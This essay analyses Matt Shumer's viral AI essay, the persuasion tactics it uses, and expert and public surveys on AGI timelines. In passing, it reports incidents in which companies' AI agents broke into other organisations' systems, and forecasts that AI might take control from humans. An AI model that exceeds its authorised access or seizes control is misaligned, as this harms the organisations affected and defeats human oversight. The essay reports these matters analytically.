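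This forecast did well. Fox puts Claude Opus 4.6, released the week before the essay, at about 12 hours but warns that the figure is noisy. In May the automated news digest Clawdbytes (2026) reported METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview as 16 hours, which the seven-month trend would have reached only in the autumn. But a non-expert would probably take "work independently for days" to mean that anybody could leave a model alone for two days with any kind of work. A model with even odds of finishing a two-day programming task does not meet that standard.

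That gap leads to the third claim, that programmers' experience "is the experience everyone else is about to have". Shumer named law, finance and medicine among other fields, and supported the claim with the story of a managing partner at a law firm who uses AI for hours every day. Kahn (2026) gave the best reply in *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*. A computer can run and test code, so developers can train a coding model by automatically rewarding it for programs that work. Nobody has an equivalent test for a legal strategy or a treatment plan, so progress there depends on human judgement, which is slower and more expensive.

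Kahn's statistics are weaker than his argument. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, human experts agreed with one another about the quality of an answer 71% of the time, and the automatic grader agreed with them 66% of the time. Kahn concluded that an automated check on professional work might be wrong a third of the time, but this treats every disagreement as an error by the grader. When two experts disagree, only one of them needs to be mistaken, and sometimes neither is. The grader did rather well, since it agreed with the experts almost as often as they agreed with each other.

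Shumer reported that the people building AI expected this to take one to five years, with some saying less. According to Kahn, the original essay added that "less" was more likely. In the Fortune version, Shumer says only that he sees "more disruption, and soon", which no event could contradict.

In his fourth claim, about jobs, Shumer wrote that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had predicted that AI "will eliminate" half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and that many in the industry thought this conservative. When Axios first reported the warning in May 2025, it wrote that AI "could" do this. Shumer didn't mention that other chief executives had disputed the prediction at Davos a few weeks before his essay appeared.

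Olson countered with labour data. The Yale Budget Lab had found no discernible disruption to the American job market since ChatGPT's launch, and in a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives, only 2% had cut jobs because of AI they had put to use. Half of those jobs had not disappeared by December 2026, but Amodei's range runs to 2030, so these findings can't refute his forecast. The survey also found that many executives had already made cuts because of what they expected AI to do. People can therefore lose their jobs because of an exaggerated claim, even if the technology falls short.

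Finally, Shumer claimed that the debate over whether AI was improving was "over", and that anyone still arguing had not used current models, had a motive to play them down, or was judging by experience from 2024. He was right that many people knew only the free versions, which were well behind the paid ones. Nahman's *The "world" according to AI pushers*, an otherwise hostile response from outside the industry, accepts that people who still mock chatbots for inventing facts have an outdated picture.

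But Shumer's description does not allow for informed disagreement, and some informed people did disagree. *“Something Big Is Happening” Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, a newsletter post by someone who teaches executives to use AI and loves Claude Code, reports that the tool made three basic mistakes on the day of writing. Non-experts are especially vulnerable to Shumer's description because it gives them a reason in advance to ignore the people who could have helped them check his other claims.

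### Testimony from someone who was there

The technology analyst Benedict Evans told subscribers to read Shumer's essay "not to agree, but to see the psychology" (Evans, 2026). Its argument rests mostly on what Shumer saw. One of its headings is "I know this is real because it happened to me first". A reader who has never written a program can't assess a benchmark but can picture a man leaving his desk and coming back to find the work done.

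Psychologists have long suspected that a single story outweighs statistics, and later research found that this depends on how the subject affects the audience. *The Differential Impact of Abstract vs. Concrete Information on Decisions* (Borgida and Nisbett, 1977) describes an experiment with students choosing psychology courses. Brief in-person comments from a few earlier students changed their choices considerably, while average ratings from dozens of students had little effect. *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts* (Freling et al., 2020) combined the results of many experiments and found that statistics usually persuade better when people are not emotionally involved. Anecdotes do better when the subject is a severe threat, or concerns people's health or them personally. An essay telling readers that they are about to lose their livelihoods describes a threat that is both severe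 and personal.

Testimony is also harder for critics to challenge than data. Marcus could point to the missing success rate in METR's figures because METR publishes its methods, but no outsider could check what happened on Shumer's computer that Monday.

The essay's other source of authority was Shumer's position. "I live in this world", he wrote, "And I'm writing this for the people in my life who don't." He added that he had been giving them "the polite, cocktail-party version", so readers felt they were now hearing what insiders tell each other. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) measured how much a source's standing can matter. Students read identical articles attributed to different sources. The experimenters attributed one article, which argued that an atomic submarine was already feasible, to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer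 or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, the net shift in opinion was about 23% of cases for trusted sources and about 7% for distrusted ones. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source.

Trusting an insider is often sensible, especially for readers with no better evidence, but Shumer's position in the industry was also a reason for caution. He runs OthersideAI, which sells an AI writing tool called HyperWrite, and he mentions in the essay that he invests in the field. The Information described this as "a concentrated economic interest in promoting this technology". In Forbes, Paulo Carvao found some of the advice sound but thought the essay read at times "like a sales pitch", because Shumer urges people to buy premium subscriptions.

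In September 2024, Shumer announced Reflection 70B as the world's top open-source model. Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* quotes The Guardian's judgement that "it was not". VentureBeat reported at the time that outside testers could not reproduce his published scores, and that he apologised for getting ahead of himself. This episode doesn't make the 2026 essay false, but readers relying on Shumer's word needed to know about it, and the essay doesn't mention it.

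Insiders who give something up are more persuasive still. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, found that even a convicted criminal could persuade people when he argued against his own interest, for stronger courts. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", the post passed 100 million views within days. Fortune (2026) noted that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. Jan Leike wrote a nearly identical post when he left OpenAI in 2024, and it drew a small fraction of that attention. Insider status alone therefore can't explain Coxon's reach, and the public mood had changed since Leike's post. In a second article, Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon gave no specific instances of negligence, and quoted the journalist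 Taylor Lorenz, who called the post "vagueposting". Leaving a job is good evidence of sincerity, but outsiders learn very little from it about what the person saw there.

### February 2020 and the reader's job

The essay opens with "Think back to February 2020", when a few people were worrying about a virus overseas and most others thought them odd. Three weeks later, the world had changed. Shumer then says AI is in the "this seems overblown" phase of something "much, much bigger than Covid".

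Comparing AI to an earlier event whose warnings came true is persuasive because readers already know how that event turned out. Many remember dismissing the early warnings and don't want to repeat the mistake. But many warnings that seem overblown are overblown, and people forget those. The comparison holds only if the warnings about AI will also come true, which is what a non-expert would need to find out.

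Critics also thought the Covid analogy got the mechanism wrong. According to TBPN Digest's (2026) summary, the hosts of the technology show TBPN said that Covid struck everybody at once, whereas AI would arrive gradually and in some industries before others. A surgeon or a teacher would not remember February 2026 as a turning point. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, added that a virus spreads regardless of institutions, while a technology has to get through budgets, regulation and liability rules before it changes anyone's work. These are good objections to the speed the analogy implies, but the eventual change could still be as large as Shumer thinks.

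*Seeing the Past in the Present* (Gilovich, 1981) showed that an analogy can sway people even when the resemblance is trivial. Political science students read about an imaginary small country threatened by a larger neighbour and recommended what the United States should do. Some versions contained incidental reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing in "Winston Churchill Hall", while others contained reminders of Vietnam. These details had no bearing on the decision, yet students who read the Second World War version favoured stronger intervention. They didn't rate the crisis as any more similar to that war than the other students did, which suggests that the association influenced them without their noticing. Shumer's comparison is explicit, so readers can at least argue with it, and many did.

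The analogy also introduces a threat. Shumer warns that "if your job happens on a screen", AI is coming for significant parts of it. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, noted that Shumer later said he hadn't meant to scare anyone, but argued that an essay opening with a pandemic that killed millions was bound to frighten people. Software shares had also just fallen steeply, which Olson thought had left the public more open to dramatic stories about AI.

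Fear tends to make messages more persuasive. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 127 papers covering more than 27,000 people and found that frightening messages had a modest but reliable effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The effect was larger when the message also told people how to protect themselves. Shumer's essay has a long section of such advice, which recommends savings, caution about debt, a $20 subscription and an hour of practice a day. Most critics thought the advice reasonable. It may also have made the forecast more convincing without providing evidence for it, because people can easily mistake wanting to act on a warning for having good reason to believe it. However, the studies dealt largely with health and safety, and researchers have not yet shown that the results apply to predictions about AI.

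### Words that invite a human reading

*AI and taste* (Manton, 2026) quotes a passage, missing from Fortune's version, in which Shumer wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had "something that felt, for the first time, like judgment. Like taste." He was describing a feeling, and he hedged again by adding that the model had taste "or something close enough". Even with these hedges, the word "taste" encourages readers to generalise from app design to law or medicine, for which the essay offers much thinner evidence. A programmer might use the word to mean that the model picks sensible layouts without detailed instructions, but most people see taste as part of a personality and assume that someone who has it in one area probably has sense in others.

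People are quick to see a mind in a machine that uses language. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT discovered this in the 1960s with ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for a keyword, rearranged the words around it by a fixed rule, and returned the result as a question. If it found no keyword, it gave a stock reply, such as a request to go on. It stored no knowledge of the world. Yet Weizenbaum recalled in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that his secretary, who had watched him build it for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Researchers now call this tendency to read understanding into a program's output the ELIZA effect.

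Anecdotes about ELIZA are more famous than the experiments that followed, which gave mixed results. *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) found that people rated a computer's performance more favorably when that computer asked for the rating, much as they would spare a person's feelings. *The CASA Theory No Longer Applies to Desktop Computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the experiment and found no such politeness. Perhaps the effect fades as people get used to a kind of machine, in which case it would be strongest with new kinds.

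ELIZA is also an imperfect comparison for current models, because it could only keep a conversation going, whereas GPT-5.3 Codex wrote programs that ran. The ELIZA effect is a reason to discount the impression that a model has judgement, but not the programs it wrote.

AI researchers can mislead themselves in a similar way when they name things. Programmers must label each part of a program, but their choice of label doesn't affect how the program runs. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott, then at MIT, complained that colleagues chose labels such as "UNDERSTAND" and then behaved as if the program understood. He called these labels "wishful mnemonics" and suggested renaming the part "G0034" to see whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something. His best example was the General Problem Solver, a puzzle-solving program of the 1950s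 whose name had caused a lot of needless excitement. McDermott proposed calling it "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

The same test helps with a claim that Shumer took from OpenAI, that GPT-5.3 Codex was "instrumental in creating itself". As Kumar notes, engineers had used early versions of the model to find bugs in its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Restated as "Engineers used an early version to help debug the final one", the claim is still impressive and a real sign that AI was speeding up AI development, but it no longer suggests a machine that reproduces without human help.

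LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, extend the complaint to the field's whole vocabulary. They argue that researchers and companies benefit because many AI terms have both a narrow technical meaning and a rich everyday one. The everyday meaning attracts attention and money, and when someone objects, speakers can say they meant the technical one. The authors call this "glosslighting". One of their examples is the paper that popularized "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The paper leaves open whether the model is "actually 'reasoning'", but its title states that the method "Elicits Reasoning".

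The Astra launch clearly fits the pattern, as OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" and also called AGI fuzzy. LaCroix and colleagues stress that no one has to intend the deception, because a field can reward ambiguous words even when everyone who uses them is sincere. This makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, since almost any successful term would fit. Their evidence consists of examples and doesn't measure what readers take the words to mean. Some borrowed words also lose their human associations with use, as "memory" has for computers.

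One experiment suggests that wording matters less than these critics assume. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, written in either human or mechanical terms. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human terms. The type of product seemed to matter more. The experiment measured trust in products rather than belief in forecasts, so words like "taste" may still have helped Shumer's case. But there is little direct evidence that vocabulary is to blame for AGI hype.

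### Why the most confident people may not be the makers

Shumer was an insider in that his company makes products using language models and he had early access to GPT-5.3 Codex. But as he says, a few hundred researchers elsewhere build the leading models, and most people in AI, himself included, build on "foundations we didn't lay".

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described people in this position in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. He examined who was certain that the missiles would hit their targets. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew how many assumptions went into them, and had doubts. People who were committed to the missile programmes but only used the figures had fewer doubts. Outsiders who distrusted the whole enterprise or favoured a rival weapon, such as the bomber, were the least certain. On a graph against distance from the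 work, uncertainty starts fairly high, dips, and then rises above its starting level. MacKenzie called the dip the "certainty trough".

People who build on AI models or invest in them may be more certain about what the technology can do than the researchers who develop it. If so, that would help to explain why confident claims reach the public so easily, because these people know enough to sound authoritative and usually have more time and reason than researchers to address a general audience. Marcus, a critic who favours other approaches to AI, would also be less certain than they are.

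MacKenzie sketched the curve from patterns in interviews and documents, not from measurements of anyone's certainty. The best-known attempt to apply it elsewhere complicated it. Myanna Lahsen (2005) spent years among climate modellers for *Seductive Simulations?* and found that they were not always the most aware of their models' faults. Some had become attached to their models, and scientists who worked with weather observations could be more critical. Makers and users were also hard to separate, because most modellers relied on components that somebody else had written.

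Nobody appears to have tested the certainty trough on AI. A test would ask model builders, people who sell products based on the models, and critics to assign probabilities to the same precisely worded forecasts, then compare how widely each group spread its probabilities. Casual observation seems to count against the theory. Amodei and Brockman run companies that make the models, and their public statements are among the boldest, though chief executives may not be close to the technical work.

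People can also sound more certain in print than they are. Shumer wrote in his essay that "we're not making predictions" and that the future was "already here". In a Business Insider interview that same week, quoted in Briefly's *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him*, he defended the essay by saying that people deserved time to prepare "even if there is a 20% chance of this happening". He was giving a threshold for speaking up, and his own estimate may have been much higher. His argument is respectable, and a 20% chance of losing a career would justify most of his advice. But the essay gave readers no sign that he would have issued the same warning at those odds.

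## What do the public and the experts expect?

When researchers have asked the public and specialists the same questions, the public has mostly expected slower progress. If claims like Shumer's persuaded most people who heard them, the public would expect powerful AI sooner than specialists do.

### One panel, three groups

The best comparison comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, made up of highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies, and policy specialists. The organisers looked for people governments would be likely to consult. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned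 that title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

Unlike respondents to an ordinary opinion poll, panelists write down their reasons and usually give a range. For the share of American work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030, the experts' median central forecast was 18% and their median low forecast was 9%. The low forecast is the value a panelist thinks the true figure has a 75% chance of exceeding. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys.

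The panel considered AGI in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Unlike OpenAI's charter, this definition excludes physical jobs such as bricklaying. But it covers every desk job, whereas the charter requires only "most" valuable work, so a system that beat nearly all lawyers and programmers but only average translators would not qualify.

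The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI in this sense would exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039, 50% by 2050, and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The assumption that AGI arrives this century makes a large difference. An 80% chance that it does, multiplied by a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if it does, gives about a 40% chance by 2050. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so AGI becomes more likely than not only in the late 2050s. (These figures are rough, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.) The institute's heading drops the assumption and gives a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050". Good Judgment, the company that manages the pool of superforecasters, makes a similar complaint about an earlier wave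 in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). It objects that the institute's blog post made the superforecasters sound "bullish" about AI beating their benchmark, while the full report was more nuanced.

Strictly speaking, the panelists were forecasting whether more than half of the LEAP panel would agree that AGI exists. Their answers therefore depend on what they expect from both the technology and their colleagues, and the disputes over GPT-5 suggest that some colleagues will be slow to agree. A footnote in the institute's summary also defines AGI differently, as a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The 2050 figure is best quoted with the longer definition in the main text.

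The next two waves covered other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) deals with catastrophes and crime, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* deals with benefits. Neither summary gives a new date for AGI, so the panel's AGI forecasts are from the spring, four months before the Astra launch.

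### The public expects less

The institute's summary gives no public median for AGI itself, so the comparison with the public uses narrower questions from the same two surveys.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year when AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 (median) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
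| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage (median) | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

The public expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks seven years later than the experts did and nine years later than the superforecasters did. Yet all three groups gave similar forecasts for the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and a result that METR published on 8 May, before the survey closed, raised the record to just over three hours.

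The public's two median forecasts are hard to reconcile. In the first, time horizons grow from 1.5 hours to 3 in about eight months. Even if they then kept adding only 1.5 hours every eight months, they would reach eight hours in 2029, not 2037. If they doubled every four to seven months, the trend Shumer relied on, they would get there during 2027. The median member of the public seems to have expected progress almost to stop. But many respondents had probably never heard of time horizons, and may have picked a number a little above the current record for the first question and a distant year for the second. The experts' forecast of 2030 also implies a marked slowdown from the trend, and only the superforecasters stayed close to it.

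The earlier waves show the same pattern on most subjects. Murphy and colleagues report that the median member of the public expected AI to assist 10% of work hours in 2030, while the experts expected 18%. The public gave a 22% chance that AI would matter at least as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution, while the experts gave 32%. Careless answers could have produced these gaps, so the researchers compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not. Neither group consistently expected more progress than the other.

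LEAP also shows how expectations changed during a period of intense publicity. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-level scale, on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, and only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. Shumer's essay, which appeared between the two surveys, may have changed many individual minds, but the panel shows no sign that it or anything else that winter made the public as a whole expect much more from AI.

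These results are evidence against the idea that hype has made the public in general expect too much. Hype could still have a strong effect on a minority without changing the median. People may also accept a slogan such as "AGI has arrived" without changing what they expect a machine to do, especially if they have only used a free chatbot. Or years of exaggerated claims may have taught people to discount all claims about AI, including the sound ones, in which case hype would make the public expect too little. LEAP can't distinguish between these explanations. Experts can also be wrong, so "too much" and "too little" here mean only more or less than the experts expect.

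### Worry about AI and beliefs about dates

Opinion polls from autumn 2026 can give the opposite impression. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from that year and found that 55% to 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each pollster worded the question differently, which probably accounts for part of the range.

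*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026), large majorities also wanted the government to protect workers and keep AI under human control. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they were optimistic about scientific advances but worried about jobs.

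None of these questions is about when AGI will arrive or whether it already has. Someone can think AI is moving too fast because they expect AGI next year, or because they expect much simpler machines to take their job. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, who pictures a line of self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. Those trucks could put him out of work even if they could do nothing but drive. Hendrix also points out that the polls followed several incidents in which companies' AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. People could reasonably want a slowdown because of those incidents, whatever they expected AI to do later.

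LEAP also found that the public was the least likely of the three groups to think AI would be good for the United States, but gave the lowest probability to a major AI disaster. The superforecasters were the most optimistic about AI's overall effect and also thought a disaster most likely. Both views are coherent, since a technology can do great good and still cause a catastrophe, or do steady harm without one. Public worry about AI is therefore not a sign that people believe the boldest forecasts.

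*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports an autumn survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The result is close to the public's, although the two groups seem to have quite different ideas of how fast AI will improve. The survey result doesn't show when researchers expect AGI, because someone who expects it in two years and someone who thinks society needs twenty years to prepare could both favour a slowdown.

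### How far apart the experts are

Groups of experts disagree with each other more than LEAP's experts disagree with the public. Murphy and colleagues noted in 2025 that leaders of the main AI companies were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and that most of the study's panel rejected such early dates. By September 2026, OpenAI's Greg Brockman personally thought AGI had arrived. A few months earlier, the median LEAP expert had put it more than twenty years away.

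Part of that gap comes from different definitions, since Brockman called AGI fuzzy and LEAP's panelists had a demanding written standard. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts, the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours says that company leaders have the best view of the next generation of models, but that an unclear definition of AGI weakens their forecasts. The review interpreted those forecasts, as of January 2025, as giving a 25% chance of AGI by 2026.

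Employees have made similar claims in more careful words. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that their companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing such research if necessary. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The statement gives no date for this automation and doesn't mention AGI. Another signatory, Shengjia Zhao, went further in a comment beside the statement, writing that the companies were "very close" to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Attributing Zhao's claim to all 1,171 signatories would misrepresent most of them.

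Several well-known forecasters outside the companies moved to much earlier dates in November 2026, after METR published a report on how fast AI was accelerating AI research. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter survey of the changes, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had shortened its timelines dramatically. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI systems might take control from humans within six to twelve months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of these changes but worried that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of an AI that could fully take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

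As Mowshowitz points out, these people are forecasting different events. An AI might take over AI research years before any system meets LEAP's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming most translators, accountants and lawyers. A forecast of 2027 for automated AI research and one of 2050 for AGI could therefore both be right. The AI Futures Project has separate names for the two stages.

They can both be right only if the second stage comes long after the first. Mowshowitz expects it to follow quickly, because an AI that does AI research could design a better successor, which would design a better one still. Someone who expects bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computer chips or of data about what a good lawyer does, would allow many more years. Much of the disagreement about dates is about how well AI can speed up its own development. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts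 and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a LEAP wave with questions about this mechanism.

The date of a forecast matters too. FutureSearch (2026) tracked a group of forecasters who publish specific predictions and update them. It defined AGI for all of them as the ability to automate most purely cognitive labour with better quality, speed and cost than humans, though it admitted that this definition fit some of their forecasts only loosely. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026), a post about the same tracker, only one of them moved to an earlier date during 2025. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved earlier. Comparing LEAP's forecasts from the spring with Christiano's from November therefore exaggerates their disagreement, because some of the panelists have probably changed their minds since.

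People still cite two older surveys when they argue about what "most researchers" think. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group with an interest in existential risk, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Aguilera Briones cites its dates, 2047 for every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A smaller survey a year earlier had given 2060 for every task. An estimate that moves thirteen years in one year is a poor guide to the exact date, but the shift to an earlier date was informative.

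The other is a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in 2025. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about a method, so the result doesn't show that most researchers think AGI is far off, though sceptics sometimes cite it as proof. A researcher could doubt that larger versions of existing systems would be enough and still expect somebody to find the missing idea within five years. Developers have also changed their methods since the survey, and it's hard to say how much they can add to a language model before it stops being a "current approach".

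Self-selected groups can give very different answers from recruited ones. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes an online survey, open to anyone, with a median forecast of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. That is 17 years earlier than the median forecast from researchers in the AI Impacts survey, although the researchers answered earlier and their definition also included physical tasks. People who volunteer to forecast AI on a website run by the team behind the scenario *AI 2027* are likely to take short timelines seriously.

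### How wording moves the answers

The AI Impacts survey shows how strongly a question's wording can affect forecasts. Researchers asked when machines could outperform humans at every task gave a 50% chance by 2047, while those asked when all occupations could be fully automated gave a 50% chance by 2116. The organisers assigned the questions at random, so the gap is unlikely to be due to one group being more optimistic. The gap was much smaller for a 10% chance, which researchers forecast by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations.

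Logically, the tasks should come last, or at the same time, because every job consists of tasks, and a machine that could do every job might still be worse than humans at some hobby. One possible explanation is that "every task" may suggest a list of separate exercises, each of which a computer might pass, while "every occupation" brings to mind a surgeon or a head teacher, whose responsibilities are hard to divide into tasks.

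The two sets of questions also differed in other ways. Before answering about all occupations, respondents considered several particular ones and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them notice obstacles. Only the questions about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The organisers could not explain the gap, and nobody knows how much each difference contributed to it.

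The form of the question affects people's forecasts, even when the event is the same. AI Impacts asked some people how likely machines were to reach a milestone within a given number of years, and asked others how many years it would take for the chance to reach a given level. The first form tended to produce later dates. The organisers averaged the two sets of answers, so the year 2047 depends partly on how they did this.

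The format in which a survey asks for a probability can change the answers enormously when the probabilities are small. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, gave a median of about 1 in 15 million. This mostly shows how badly people handle very small probabilities, and it would be unfair to apply the same discount to a median date for AGI. But it is a good reason to check how a survey obtained any frightening percentage.

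LEAP's first wave also had a problem. The organisers described three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid. They asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at that time, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. On average, the experts answered 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow". In the first version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues reported these figures as the chances that the average expert gave to rapid and slow progress.

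*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post by the blogger titotal, discusses why this doesn't follow. A predicted share of votes is not a probability. A political analyst who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, two panelists who expected 30% of their colleagues to choose "slow" would both have answered 30%, even if one was almost certain of that share and the other thought it barely more likely than not. Their answers don't show how likely either thought slow progress was.

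The institute accepted the point in December 2025 and changed its summary to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" progress was rapid. A co-author of the paper defended asking about colleagues' future judgement because it gives the organisers something to score when there is no objective measure of "rapid progress". This is a reasonable defence of the question, but not of the original summary. The AGI question in the eighth wave also refers to what panelists will agree on, but the institute asked for a probability and a year, so the same error doesn't affect the 80% or 2050 figures.

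Critics also objected to the scenarios. Even in the "slow" one, the slowest the survey offered, AI can handle about half of freelance software jobs that would take a skilled person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. A commenter on titotal's post noted that forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did not expect a comparable robot until mid-2032. The author replied that "best match" covered slower outcomes too, and mentioned that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. That reply is awkward because it means well-informed people disagreed about whether the same description of AI had already come true or would not until after 2030.

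### What a median hides and who does not answer

A headline that gave only the median forecast, the one in the middle, would make experts seem to agree more than they do. Murphy and colleagues found that about half (51%) of the variation in LEAP forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. On one question, a quarter of the experts expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

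Individual forecasts can be just as wide. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, became famous for *AI 2027*, and people often describe him as predicting superintelligence in 2027. In January 2026 he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after 2195. His colleague Eli Lifland's range ran from 2028 to 2165. The group shortened its timelines in the autumn, after giving these ranges. People tend to drop such ranges first when they retell a forecast, although these make the forecast much more modest than its reputation.

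The early part of a forecast range often matters more than the middle. The LEAP experts' answers imply a roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039. For a student choosing a career or a government deciding whether to prepare, that chance is more important than whether the median is 2047 or 2050. Reporting only that "experts say 2050" leaves it out and makes the experts sound more relaxed than they are.

Surveys also miss the views of people who don't take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, so roughly one in seven answered. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and declined. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions required respondents to assume that machines would eventually be able to outperform humans at every task, which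 not every researcher accepts.

If many sceptics refused for Dietterich's reason, the survey's dates are too early. But researchers who expected AGI within a few years may have been too busy building it to respond, or their employers may have preferred them not to. The low response rate therefore makes the result less certain, but we can't tell from it whether the dates are too early or too late. LEAP avoids some of this problem by recruiting particular people, but it can keep only those willing to spend most of an hour on a survey every month.

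FutureSearch found that most of the best-known people in AI make no specific predictions, and that those who do seldom update them. Its tracker therefore follows forecasters few non-experts have heard of. The executives who make headlines rarely give a probability, a definition and a date for the same claim.

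## Who counts as an expert on the future of AI?

LEAP's expert panel includes AI scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists, hardly any of whom predict technology for a living. According to 80,000 Hours, nobody is an expert on when AGI will arrive, and different groups have different weaknesses. That is a little too bleak, because some people know far more than others about parts of the question.

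### Building AI and predicting it

Someone who trains language models knows which methods work and may see results months before the public does. But the date of AGI also depends on how many chips factories can make, how long investors keep paying, what governments allow, and how hard the unsolved problems turn out to be. As 80,000 Hours points out, a specialist in one kind of algorithm can publish AI papers without being good at judging trends across the field or putting probabilities on them.

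In the AI Impacts survey of researchers, the median answer was a 10% chance that machines could do an AI researcher's job, the one job all the respondents knew firsthand, by 2043. Yet the same survey's forecast was a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2047. Different respondents may have answered the two questions, but the answers are still hard to reconcile.

Builders can also be too pessimistic. In a 1908 speech, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903.

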